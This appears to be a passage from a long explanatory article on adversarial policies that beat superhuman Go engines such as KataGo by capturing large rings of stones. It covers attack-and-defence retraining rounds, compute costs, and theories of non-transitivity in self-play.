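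The fall from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 82% and 72% could easily be. The last two victims also used more search threads to explore branches of the tree in parallel, with 10 threads at a million visits and 1,024 at 10 million. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make an engine weaker, so a single-threaded search of 10 million visits might have resisted the attack better, but it would have taken impractically long.

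The adversary did at least as well against the unpatched Latest, so its attack, unlike the seki trick, doesn't depend on the patch. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against Latest with 8,192 visits on each board size it had trained on, from 7×7 to 19×19. It built rings only on boards of at least 12×12, and it won only on those boards. A player with more general skill than KataGo should have won on the smaller boards too.

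### Scripted players and human amateurs

Any sufficiently strange opponent might confuse KataGo, in which case the adversary would not have needed to learn anything very specific. Wang and colleagues tested this with four scripted players, much as Gleave and colleagues had tried random movement against their robots. One script played random legal moves anywhere. Another, called Edge, played random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. A third filled the board in a spiral from the edge, and the last mirrored its opponent's moves across a diagonal. All four passed in reply if KataGo passed and a second pass would win the game.

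Edge won 45% of its games as White against the original Latest without search, which shows how easily an opponent could exploit the early pass. But the scripts usually won because of White's komi and almost never won as Black. The pass-adversary won with both colours, often by more than 50 points, so it had learned to do more than play near the edge and wait for a pass.

None of the scripts did well once Latest had at least 4 visits. Against patched Latest, the scripts failed even when the engine played without search, although the mirror player occasionally won. Strange play alone therefore doesn't explain the cyclic-adversary's perfect record against the same victim.

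The novice who beat the pass-adversary also won both games against the cyclic-adversary, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. Two games are little evidence, so Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic-adversary as a public bot on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games, and the server ranked it around 17 kyu. Kyu ranks run from about 30 for a beginner down to 1, and stronger amateurs hold dan ranks. GNU Go, an old program that is weak by modern standards, ranks between 10 and 11 kyu on the same server.

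By the Elo formula, winning 97.3% of games against Latest with 4,096 visits would put the cyclic-adversary about 620 points above it, and Latest at that setting is already rated far above every human. No plausible error in a KGS ranking could explain the gap between a 17-kyu player and one that strong. Other bots on the server also lost to the ring attack.

These games may have put the adversaries at somewhat of a disadvantage, because their search modelled every human opponent as Latest without search and so predicted that people would make KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, because the adversaries often failed even against other KataGo checkpoints, but no one tested this on people. Even if a better model did help, an adversary that had to predict each opponent's particular mistakes to win would not be a strong player in general.

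### Attacking other engines

Wang and colleagues next played the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against two other Go engines. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. Both engines won most of their games against Latest when Latest used 128 visits, a setting at which it is estimated to be superhuman.

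These rates are low, and the samples are small enough that the true figures could be about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF. But a 17-kyu player would ordinarily have almost no chance against either engine, so the weakness seems to extend beyond KataGo. The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and so it often mispredicted its opponents' moves.

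Rating estimates put ELF about 700 points below Latest with 4,096 visits. A player who beat Latest at that setting by being stronger should have beaten ELF in nearly every game, but the adversary lost more than 96% of its games against ELF.

### A human using the ring attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He is an expert player, ranked 6 dan, but far too weak to beat a superhuman engine in ordinary play. On KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and the strongest bot available there at the time. Its operators had no connection with Wang and colleagues.

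He followed the same general plan each time. He placed a small group where the engine would surround it, then surrounded the engine's ring from outside, and made the capture certain before the engine reacted. Meanwhile, he had to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when the engines used 100,000 visits per move. In the KataGo game, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

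Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a handicap, letting it place extra stones before he made his first move. He won with handicaps of three, five and nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to any opponent. In the nine-stone game, Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps, and the engine could easily have saved its ring or captured important stones, but it did neither and resigned at move 227.

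These wins also suggest that the attack doesn't rely on an exact sequence of moves or a delicate pattern of stones, which a person could hardly have reproduced in fresh games. Pelrine had no access to the bot's network and couldn't run a search against it, so knowing the strategy was enough. Other players have since used it to beat the strong engines KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

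### Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. Unlike Pelrine, Shin received a handicap and won by ordinary good play. He took Black and began every game with two stones already on the board.

Shin lost the first game against KataGo by resignation on 17 July (이데일리, *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패*, 2026). According to that report, the handicap would change with the results, but it stayed at two stones. Shin won the second game by 4.5 points on 19 July (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026) and the third by 11.5 points in 221 moves on 21 July (이, *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*, 2026).

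The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, followed by 30-second overtime, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and, as 羊城晚报 noted, could not search during his turns. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards.

The Yangcheng Evening News valued the two stones at about 17 points, and Shin tried to protect this lead. In the second game, he chose a long opening sequence that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He survived a difficult middle-game fight and held on through the endgame. In the third, he avoided large fights and steadily built territory, and the computer's estimate of his winning chances never fell below 99%.

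Shin's result fits an ordinary ranking in which KataGo is stronger than the best human, who is stronger than amateurs. The handicap made up for the difference in strength between him and KataGo. Three games are too few to measure that difference precisely, but the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as cited in 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reported that before the match KataGo had dominated professionals who received two stones.

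Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, yet he beat a version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. He could do this because he knew which mistake the engine would make, whereas Shin won by playing good Go and needed a head start himself. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the players faced different versions of KataGo, and its developers had been training it on ring positions since December 2022.

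## Retraining the adversary after the engine is patched

KataGo began training on ring positions in mid-December 2022, after Wang and colleagues published an early version of their attack. Wu picked mid-attack positions from the cyclic-adversary's games and spent several hours adding variations by hand. The variations gave the same group different numbers of liberties or eyes, so that the network would train on both safe rings and similar unsafe ones. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from such positions.

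The defence gradually became effective against the old adversary. With 200 visits, the last 60-block network from before the change lost all 50 games to the cyclic-adversary. The 60-block network of May 2023 lost 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) without search, and none of 400 with 1,600 visits. About an eighth of that network's training steps came after the change. KataGo's other network designs improved about as much from the same amount of new data.

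These results could mean that KataGo had learned to judge rings correctly, or only that it had learned to handle this adversary's rings. To find out which, an attacker freezes the patched network as the new victim and resumes training an existing adversary against it, using the adversary's old weights and game data. The adversary now loses nearly every game at the victim's usual settings, so it needs a new curriculum that starts with a version of the victim it can sometimes beat, usually the same network with very few visits. After that, the training is ordinary victim-play.

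### The first retraining, in 2023

Wang and colleagues resumed training from the finished cyclic-adversary. Its first new victim was a 60-block network from early 2023, at 32, then 128, 512 and 1,600 visits. It then trained against the May 2023 network, starting at 32 visits and doubling up to 2,048. The curriculum advanced whenever the adversary's win rate reached 75%.

The retraining took 1,154.9 V100 GPU-days, about half as many as the original adversary's training. The adversary then won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May network with 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 (17.5%) with 100,000. It still won by capturing rings. In the game that Wang and colleagues published, the ring was in the middle of one side of the board instead of in the corner, as before.

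Retraining reduced the adversary's win rate against Latest from 97.3% to 55.8%. The adversary also did much worse against an 18-block KataGo network with a different design, winning 12.75% of games at 4,096 visits.

Wang and colleagues stopped the run for a conference deadline while the win rate was still rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. From "rough eyeballing" of the curve, they guessed that the adversary might win 90% of games at 4,096 visits after about 10,000 GPU-days, nearly 40% of the compute used to train the victim. That would mean a gain of about 14 percentage points each time the compute doubled. The guess is unreliable because two crashes had disturbed the run and the win rate can't keep rising by the same amount with each doubling as it nears 100%. But retraining was clearly harder than the original attack, and Wang and colleagues thought that much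 more adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of compute.

### Later KataGo networks

Tseng and colleagues tested this on networks from December 2023 and May 2024. By then, Wu had added new ring positions as Go players found them online, and a few tenths of a percent of self-play games started from them. The December network had received 3.3 times as much of this training as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network 4.7 times as much, measured in rows of game data since the defence began.

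In the table, the cost share is the total compute used to train an adversary, including the compute used to train the adversary it started from, as a percentage of the victim's training compute. The "early checkpoint" is the copy of the cyclic-adversary saved before it learned to capture rings.

| Adversary | Victim | Start | Added GPU-days | Cost share | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 retraining | May 2023 | cyclic-adversary | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
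| continuous-adversary | December 2023 | 2023 retraining | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| gift-adversary | December 2023 | early checkpoint | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| big-adversary | May 2024 | 2023 retraining | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |

The continuous-adversary still captures rings, but the arrangement of stones inside them is nearly always the same, while the original adversary varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence blocked many forms of the attack and left a narrower set that still worked. Consistent with this, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the attack by hand against the December network with 512 visits, and had to copy the shape carefully.

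The gift-adversary, whose curriculum ended at 512 visits, learned an attack that relies on the superko rule and doesn't involve a ring. The attack uses three points in a row, surrounded by stones of both colours, with a victim stone in the middle and the outer points empty. The victim adds a stone on the left. The adversary plays on the right, which fills the last liberty of the two victim stones and captures them. Superko then forbids the victim from playing in the middle to capture the stone on the right, because that would leave one victim stone in the middle and both outer points empty, exactly as before the victim added its stone. The victim has to play elsewhere, and the adversary brings a dead group back to life.

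Giving up the two stones is a strange mistake that a human player would not make. The victim would gain nothing from the exchange even if it were allowed to recapture. KataGo had also trained under superko, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

The gift-adversary's win rate drops sharply once the victim uses more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine, who could reproduce the trick only against a victim without search, suggests that the victim must rate the gift highly enough to play it but not search much further in that part of the board, because the punishment follows within a few moves. The adversary would therefore have to balance the victim's search across the whole board, which gets harder as the victim searches more. In a ring attack, by contrast, the adversary can postpone the capture until it lies beyond the victim's search.

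The trick also depends on the opponent, as the gift-adversary won no games against Latest, even at 4 visits. Yet Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the gift positions too. The misjudgement therefore seems to be common, but the adversary learned how to lead one particular network into it.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift-adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. This patch took effect faster than the December 2022 patch.

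The big-adversary learned to beat the patched engine in 293 GPU-days of training. Training stopped at 1,024 victim visits because games at higher counts took too much compute, although the win rate was still climbing. The adversary's rings are long and enclose a large group of its own stones. Pelrine found this version much easier to copy and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

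Counting the 2023 retraining, the big-adversary had used 1,448 GPU-days beyond the original cyclic-adversary, and it won 75% of its games against a network with extensive adversarial training. Wang and colleagues had guessed that a 90% win rate against a different network, with far less adversarial training, would take 10,000 GPU-days. The two figures are only loosely comparable, but the gap suggests that extrapolating from one run is unreliable, since the next run may find a form of the attack that the patch covers less well.

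### An engine built on a transformer

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. A ring can span much of the board, so this design was a plausible cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine around a vision transformer, which can combine information from the whole board in a single layer. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it plays at about the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and is superhuman with 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

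The original cyclic-adversary, which had never played this engine before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits and did better at very low visit counts. Tseng and colleagues therefore started training from that adversary, repeatedly doubling the engine's visits from 1 to 2,048. After another 409 GPU-days, the resulting ViT-adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. It also beat a small convolutional network that they had trained as a control, so the weakness it exploited was not specific to transformers.

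The ViT-adversary is an exception in how much compute it required. Its training, including that of the original cyclic-adversary, took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% of the victim's compute, so training a second copy of the victim would have taken far less. The retraining alone took 73% as much compute as the victim. The result is good evidence that replacing convolution with a transformer does not remove the weakness, but it can't show that the transformer engine took little compute to exploit.

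### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could patch only the attacks that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks by retraining the victim and the adversary in turn, starting with Latest and the cyclic-adversary. In each round they retrained the victim against the newest adversary, then froze the victim and retrained the adversary against it. They call the round-*n* victim v*n* and the round-*n* adversary a*n*, so v1 learned to resist the original cyclic-adversary and a1 learned to beat v1.

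In the defence half of a round, the victim played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. Each self-play game produces twice as much training data for the policy head, because the network learns from both sides' moves, so about 90% of that data came from self-play. In earlier trials, a self-play share of 80% or less often made the victim weaker at normal Go, and 95% or more slowed its progress against the adversary. Even with this mixture, the victims lost a little strength. At 4,096 visits, v9 is rated 107 Elo points below Latest, though still far above any human.

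| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the victim used in attack training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In the defence half, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, but few reached 100%. At 16 visits, the victims still lost a substantial share of games, even though the adversary's strategy was crude and they had met it in thousands of training games.

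Training the adversary became harder from the fourth round on. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the adversaries improved slowly and ended with poor win rates against victims that used 16 or more visits. Tseng and colleagues doubt that this means the defence was beginning to work, because a9 later beat all nine victims, even at 4,096 visits. They think the stalled adversaries kept refining the first partly successful version of the attack and never found a better one. But a9 was the last adversary and had the most training, so v5, v6 and v8 may still have taken longer to exploit than the other victims.

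Stopping a slow run early is risky. Tseng and colleagues had planned to end the seventh attack at 200 million steps, but the win rate began to climb faster at about 190 million, so they extended the run. They cut rounds 6 and 8 short to save compute, and admit that a victim may learn little from training against a weak adversary.

All nine adversaries captured rings, but the details changed from round to round. a2 built a very large group inside the ring. From a4 to a6, the inner group was small, and the adversary first claimed the surrounding area and then let the victim break in. a7 and a8 added ko fights. a9 began with two kos, then dropped them for a small diamond of stones. A human who knows how to beat one of these attacks can beat them all, but the victims had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

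Against v9, a9 won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total compute was 26% of v9's, or about a third if v9's figure excludes the 6,333 GPU-days spent on the adversaries v9 trained against.

a9 also did well against the KataGo network of December 2023, which it had never played in training. It won 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. In the other direction, the continuous-adversary, trained on KataGo's own releases, won only 5% against v9. Nine rounds had therefore protected v9 against an attack that still beat KataGo, while producing another attack that beat both.

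### Fresh attacks on the final victim

a9 had an advantage that an outsider would lack, because it descended from adversaries trained against v1 to v8. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that met only the finished v9.

The atari-adversary started from the early checkpoint, and its curriculum repeatedly doubled v9's visits from 1 to 512. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using a total of 5% as much compute as v9's training. After 500 GPU-days it was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, so it learned to exploit v9 at that level sooner than the original adversary had with Latest. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its progress had levelled off.

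Its attack uses the bamboo joint, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The shape is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the empty points, the owner plays on the other. In one game on the project website's page *Iterated adversarial training*, v9 forms its first joint on move 24 and more on moves 28 and 52, and by move 102 its stones form a large ring. The adversary surrounds the ring, leaving many of its own stones in atari, and finally threatens to cut one of the joints. v9 protects the joint, but this fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. v9 could have saved it by capturing almost any of the adversary's stones in atari.

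The stall-adversary started from the finished cyclic-adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training, during which v9's visits doubled repeatedly from 8 to 512. It won 91% of games against v9 at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Its total compute share was 9%. It opens by passing several times. When it plays Black, its attack fails without a KataGo setting that stops v9 from passing in reply and winning on komi. Tseng and colleagues expect that an adversary trained without the setting would have found another ring attack.

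The gift-, atari- and stall-adversaries all searched with 600 visits against victims with 512, so they might have been winning by looking further ahead. Tseng and colleagues tested this by reducing the adversaries' search. The adversaries still won 55% to 91% of games with 64 visits, and 13% to 29% with no search. Extra search helped them, but it can't account for most of their wins.

v9 is therefore easy to exploit at 512 visits, a level at which it is already superhuman, and harder at 4,096. Whether it is really robust there is unknown. The original cyclic-adversary also seemed stuck before its sudden success against deep search, and no one can tell from the atari-adversary's curve whether it had reached its limit or was about to do the same. a9's wins prove that v9 does have exploitable weaknesses at high visit counts.

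### Where to start, and who pays

An attacker who has an old adversary must decide how much of its training to keep. Tseng and colleagues started from the early checkpoint, which had been trained for only 164 GPU-days, and produced the atari-adversary, the only attack in their study that does not use a ring. The checkpoint still influenced the new attack, whose loose stones and final threat to a connection closely resemble what the checkpoint was already doing against Latest.

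Starting late saves training time. The stall- and big-adversaries needed 211 and 293 additional GPU-days, compared with about 1,240 for the atari-adversary and 1,700 for the gift-adversary. It may also help at high visit counts, because the adversary starts with an attack that already works against deep search, although the stall-adversary gained little from this. It probably makes sense to test an engine both ways, since a late start takes less compute to check whether the patch covers variations of the known attack, and an early start may find a different attack.

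Across the nine rounds, the attack halves took 5,114 GPU-days and the defence halves 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. A defender can neutralise any known adversary with a few dozen GPU-days of training, but has to find the attacks first and so must run both halves, while an attacker needs just one attack that works. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers. They see the compute needed to find attacks as the bottleneck, and suggest that a more efficient method could supply enough varied adversaries for this kind of training to succeed.

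### ResTNet, and the networks since 2024

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ResTNet, a network design that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. They trained two ten-block networks for 19×19 Go, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks, on a million games between strong amateurs. For openings, they used positions that already contained a ring, taken from 24 of the cyclic adversary's published games against KataGo. Each network played 30 games from each opening against the original adversary.

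The adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against ResTNet. ResTNet also predicted more accurately who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game. Both improvements came from the change of design alone, without adversarial training.

However, the games began with a ring already in place, so they measure how well a network escapes the trap but not how often it would fall into one. The networks were also far weaker than KataGo's best; Ju and colleagues measured their strength against small KataGo networks with 10 blocks. Most importantly, they did not retrain the adversary. KataGo's May 2023 network did even better against the original adversary, losing 5.9% of games without search, but then lost nearly half its games at 4,096 visits to a retrained one. ResTNet's 23.91% is best read as a starting point that the adversary could improve on with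 further training.

As of 2026, the newest KataGo network with a published attack appears to be the one from May 2024, which the big-adversary beat. KataGo began releasing a stronger 28-block design that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because doing so would have required merging a new version of KataGo into their modified code.

According to KataGo's training site, the main run received its first transformer networks in August 2026, and one of them is now its strongest. The ViT-adversary's success is a reason to doubt that the new networks are immune to attack. But the engine it beat was small and had no adversarial training, whereas KataGo's run had included ring positions for years before it switched to transformers. Testing this would require adapting the victim-play code to the new networks and training an adversary against one of them.

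## Why a weak player can beat a strong one

The cyclic-adversary loses to amateurs but beats a version of KataGo rated far above any human. This is possible because a player can do well against almost everyone and still consistently lose to one opponent. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how KataGo developed this weakness, some with much stronger evidence than others.

### A loop in rock-paper-scissors

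Suppose a victim plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

| Opponent's strategy | Wins | Losses | Average result against the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Always paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Always scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Always-paper beats the victim by 0.1 a game, the victim beats always-scissors by 0.1, and always-scissors beats always-paper every time. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game transitive if such loops never occur. Writing u(π_i, π_j) for the average result of strategy π_i against π_j, a transitive game satisfies

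$$u(\pi_i, \pi_j) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ u(\pi_j, \pi_k) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u(\pi_i, \pi_k) > 0$$

for every three strategies.

The value of rock-paper-scissors, or the average result of perfect play, is 0, so the victim's exploitability is what a best response earns. The best response is to always play paper, which makes the exploitability 0.1. No mixture of moves can earn more, because it earns an average of the three results in the table. An attacker who had found only an even mixture of rock and paper would earn 0.05 and could conclude only that the exploitability is at least that much. A trained adversary in Go likewise gives a lower bound on its victim's exploitability.

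Always-paper has an exploitability of 1, since always-scissors beats it every time. The winner of this match is ten times as exploitable as the loser. Only a player who chooses each move with probability one third has an exploitability of 0, and that player breaks even on average against everyone, including always-paper. To profit from a particular opponent's habits, a player has to favor some moves over others, which makes it exploitable too.

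The cyclic-adversary wins 97.3% of games against Latest at 4,096 visits, so Latest's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. At 10 million visits the adversary wins 72%, so the exploitability is at least 0.44. A better adversary could raise either bound, so the true exploitability may not be lower at 10 million visits.

It is puzzling that self-play left KataGo with a weakness that a player weaker than most amateurs can exploit. A high win rate alone would not be surprising, since a perfect player would probably also beat KataGo in most games. Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots, because no program can compute perfect play in a game with about 10^172 possible positions, but they expected self-play to have already removed the ones that are easy to find.

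### What self-play guarantees

In theory, a player can learn an unexploitable strategy from its own games. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, a player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of its opponent's past moves.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses the best response to its own past moves, starting with rock and switching whenever two moves are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then repeatedly plays rock, paper and scissors three times each. After 99 rounds, it has played rock 34 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the best response to that mixture scores about 0.01 a game. The player keeps changing moves, but its average play approaches the unexploitable strategy of playing each move a third of the time.

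Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns only to beat the version before it. A version that always plays rock is replaced by one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, but after three improvements the player is back where it started. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out that self-play assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats the latest one should also beat all the earlier ones. In a game with loops, they note, a series of such improvements can produce no overall improvement.

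Brown's method treats a game as a single choice from a list of complete strategies, and in a game with many moves that list grows exponentially. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) adapts the method to games with successive moves. This version is still guaranteed to converge, and its computational requirements grow linearly instead of exponentially, but it has to work through the whole game, which is infeasible for Go. The paper also introduces a practical version that uses machine learning to approximate the exact one.

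KataGo's training does not meet the conditions for the guarantee. Its current network plays against itself, not against an average of every earlier version. It trains on a window of recent games, and its search finds good moves but not exact best responses. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect KataGo to be unexploitable.

No one has shown that KataGo went in circles during training, learning to protect rings and later forgetting how, and there are reasons to doubt it. Balduzzi and colleagues associate such loops with games in which players move simultaneously or have hidden information, and Go has neither feature. A perfect Go player has a best move in every position and never needs to randomise. The ring attack that beat Latest also worked well against cp127, a much earlier checkpoint, which suggests that KataGo had never learned to handle these rings.

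### Whether loops disappear among strong players

Self-play can go wrong in games with loops, but the problem might fade as players improve. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares the set of all strategies in a game to a spinning top. A strategy's height on the top represents its general strength, and the top's width at each height represents the number of loops among strategies of that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards perfect play, because there are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own blind spots, but fewer ways to play almost perfectly.

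Czarnecki and colleagues proved that a wide class of games has this shape, and tested the idea on nine games. Later studies found it in records of human play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS and counted the loops of three that pass through each strategy. One way to do this is to build a matrix A in which A_ij is 1 if strategy i beats strategy j and 0 otherwise. The number of loops through i is then

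$$(A^3)_{ii} = \sum_{j,k} A_{ij}\,A_{jk}\,A_{ki}$$

*JiangJun* (2023) examined more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. Loops were most common at average win rates of around 40% to 60% and became rarer towards both extremes.

If the same holds for Go, results between players as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Wang and colleagues present their attack as evidence against this, because their loop includes an engine that beats professionals. How much the attack counts against the spinning top depends on which players are compared.

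Czarnecki and colleagues sort strategies into levels with Nash clustering, which finds a mixture of the available strategies that none of them can beat. The strategies in that mixture form the top level. The method then removes them and repeats the process with the rest. Suppose the only players are Latest at 4,096 visits, the cyclic-adversary and an amateur, where Latest always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary. The unbeatable mixture is then about 34% Latest, 34% adversary and 32% amateur, so all three are on the same level.

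The measured shape depends on which players are in the pool. Suppose we add an engine that is as strong as Latest but lacks its weakness to rings. If the new engine also beats Latest more often than not, it occupies the top level alone, and the other three drop to the level below. The chess and Xiangqi records come from people who played many different opponents, and none of them had trained for a million games against one opponent that could not change. A narrow tip in those records is therefore weak evidence of how a strong player would do against a specialist.

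The attack shows that an engine can be better than every human and still be vulnerable to loops. It does not refute the spinning top, because the narrow tip lies near perfect play, and KataGo could be far above human level and still far below that. The attack is also consistent with Czarnecki and colleagues' argument that the shape of these games explains why training needs a population of different strategies, not just a single agent playing against itself.

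### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

A network learns from the positions in its training data. An opponent that can reach other kinds of position may find mistakes that training never corrected.

Wang and colleagues found that near the end of 250 of the pass-adversary's games, Latest's predictions of the final score had a mean squared error of 49,742, compared with 3.18 for the adversary's network. Taking the square root, Latest's typical error was about 223 points on a board of 361.

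Mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Latest's average error was about 221 points, and the square of that is about 98% of its mean squared error. Latest therefore made nearly the same mistake every time, rather than erring erratically in confusing positions. A consistent mistake is far more useful to an attacker than occasional large errors.

In a ring attack, the errors also start long before the decisive capture. Wang and colleagues scored Latest's forecasts with cross-entropy, which is −log p for a forecast that gave the actual result probability p. Giving the eventual winner a 50% chance scores 0.69, and giving it a 1% chance scores 4.6. In games that Latest lost to the cyclic-adversary while using 4,096 visits, its score stayed above its self-play level for most of the game and came close to that level only about 40 to 50 moves before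 the end.

These measurements show that Latest's predictions are much worse in the adversaries' games, but the cause is less certain. Wang and colleagues conjecture that Latest misjudged the passing trick because such games differ so much from its self-play games.

In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an early 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Wu estimated that large rings whose stones are not already safe for other reasons probably occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Wu suspects that the network learned a simple way of counting liberties that counts some more than once when a group forms a ring. Since this method works in more than 99.9% of games, training did little to push the network toward a more complicated one. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the shortage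 of examples were the main reasons for the weakness.

The closest thing to a test of this idea came when Wu added ring positions to KataGo's training. He reported that within two months the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. Ordinary training over the same period is unlikely to explain the change. Wang and colleagues compared the internal activity of nine checkpoints, spaced at roughly equal intervals of training, on a ring position. The two that had trained on rings differed from Latest much more than the other checkpoints did.

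More examples helped, as the explanation predicts, but retrained adversaries soon won with different rings. The new rings may also have been unfamiliar, or the network may be unable to learn a rule that covers all rings, and the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Unfamiliar moves alone are not enough to defeat KataGo, since the scripted players made very strange moves and almost never beat the patched version. The problem specifically involves rings of stones. Wu found that the misjudgement often disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside it remained surrounded. When Wang and colleagues opened a ring by changing one or two stones, many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the position very differently, although the change hardly affected the score and left the best moves the same.

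KataGo also misplays some strange positions without any adversary. Wang and colleagues built one in which Black has several columns of stones with two empty points between neighbours. If White plays on one of the two points, Black should play on the other. If White plays elsewhere, Black can join any two columns. Once all the columns are joined, Black captures a large white group and wins. A beginner could follow this rule, but when KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that the difficulty is following the rule for many moves without a mistake.

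This position would almost never arise in a real game, so the weakness is of little use to an opponent. Victim-play finds only weaknesses that the adversary can reach by playing from an empty board.

### One reliable line is enough

An ordinary opponent comes across a player's weak spots by accident, whereas an attacker can aim for the same one in every game. Suppose Go contained 5,000 kinds of situation, and an engine had a 0.1% chance of being unable to handle each. An opponent who met them at random would run into a weak spot about once in a thousand situations. The chance that the engine has at least one is

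$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

and an attacker who can reliably reach that one will win every game. These numbers are invented, and the weak spots of a real engine are not independent. But the attacker's advantage is part of the definition of exploitability, which counts only the single worst opponent. This part of the explanation is logic and needs no experiment.

It does not explain why the attacker can be so weak. Go programs have had other weaknesses that did not let poor players win consistently. Wang and colleagues list several:

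- Programs often misread ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Wu dealt with this by giving KataGo's network the answer from a separate calculation.
- Some complicated openings require unusual moves at exact moments. Wu added a large collection of these to KataGo's training.
- An opponent can copy the program's moves in mirror image, but this fails if a good move happens to break the symmetry.

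According to Wang and colleagues, the ring weakness is unusual in three ways. It affects the best programs even when they search heavily, it consistently decides the game, and exploiting it does not require an exact sequence of moves. The last two probably explain how a weak player can use it. Capturing a large ring can gain so many points that the adversary can play badly over most of the board and still win, whereas an adversary who gained only five points from a trick would have to play well enough elsewhere to keep them.

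Learning one trick also takes less training than learning the whole game. The cyclic-adversary trained on 1.01 million games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million used to train Latest. It used about 14% as much compute (2,223 V100 GPU-days compared with at least 15,881), a higher share because the victim searched heavily in the later training games. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, won 94% of its games against patched Latest at 4,096 visits. The pass-adversary needed 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train its victim.

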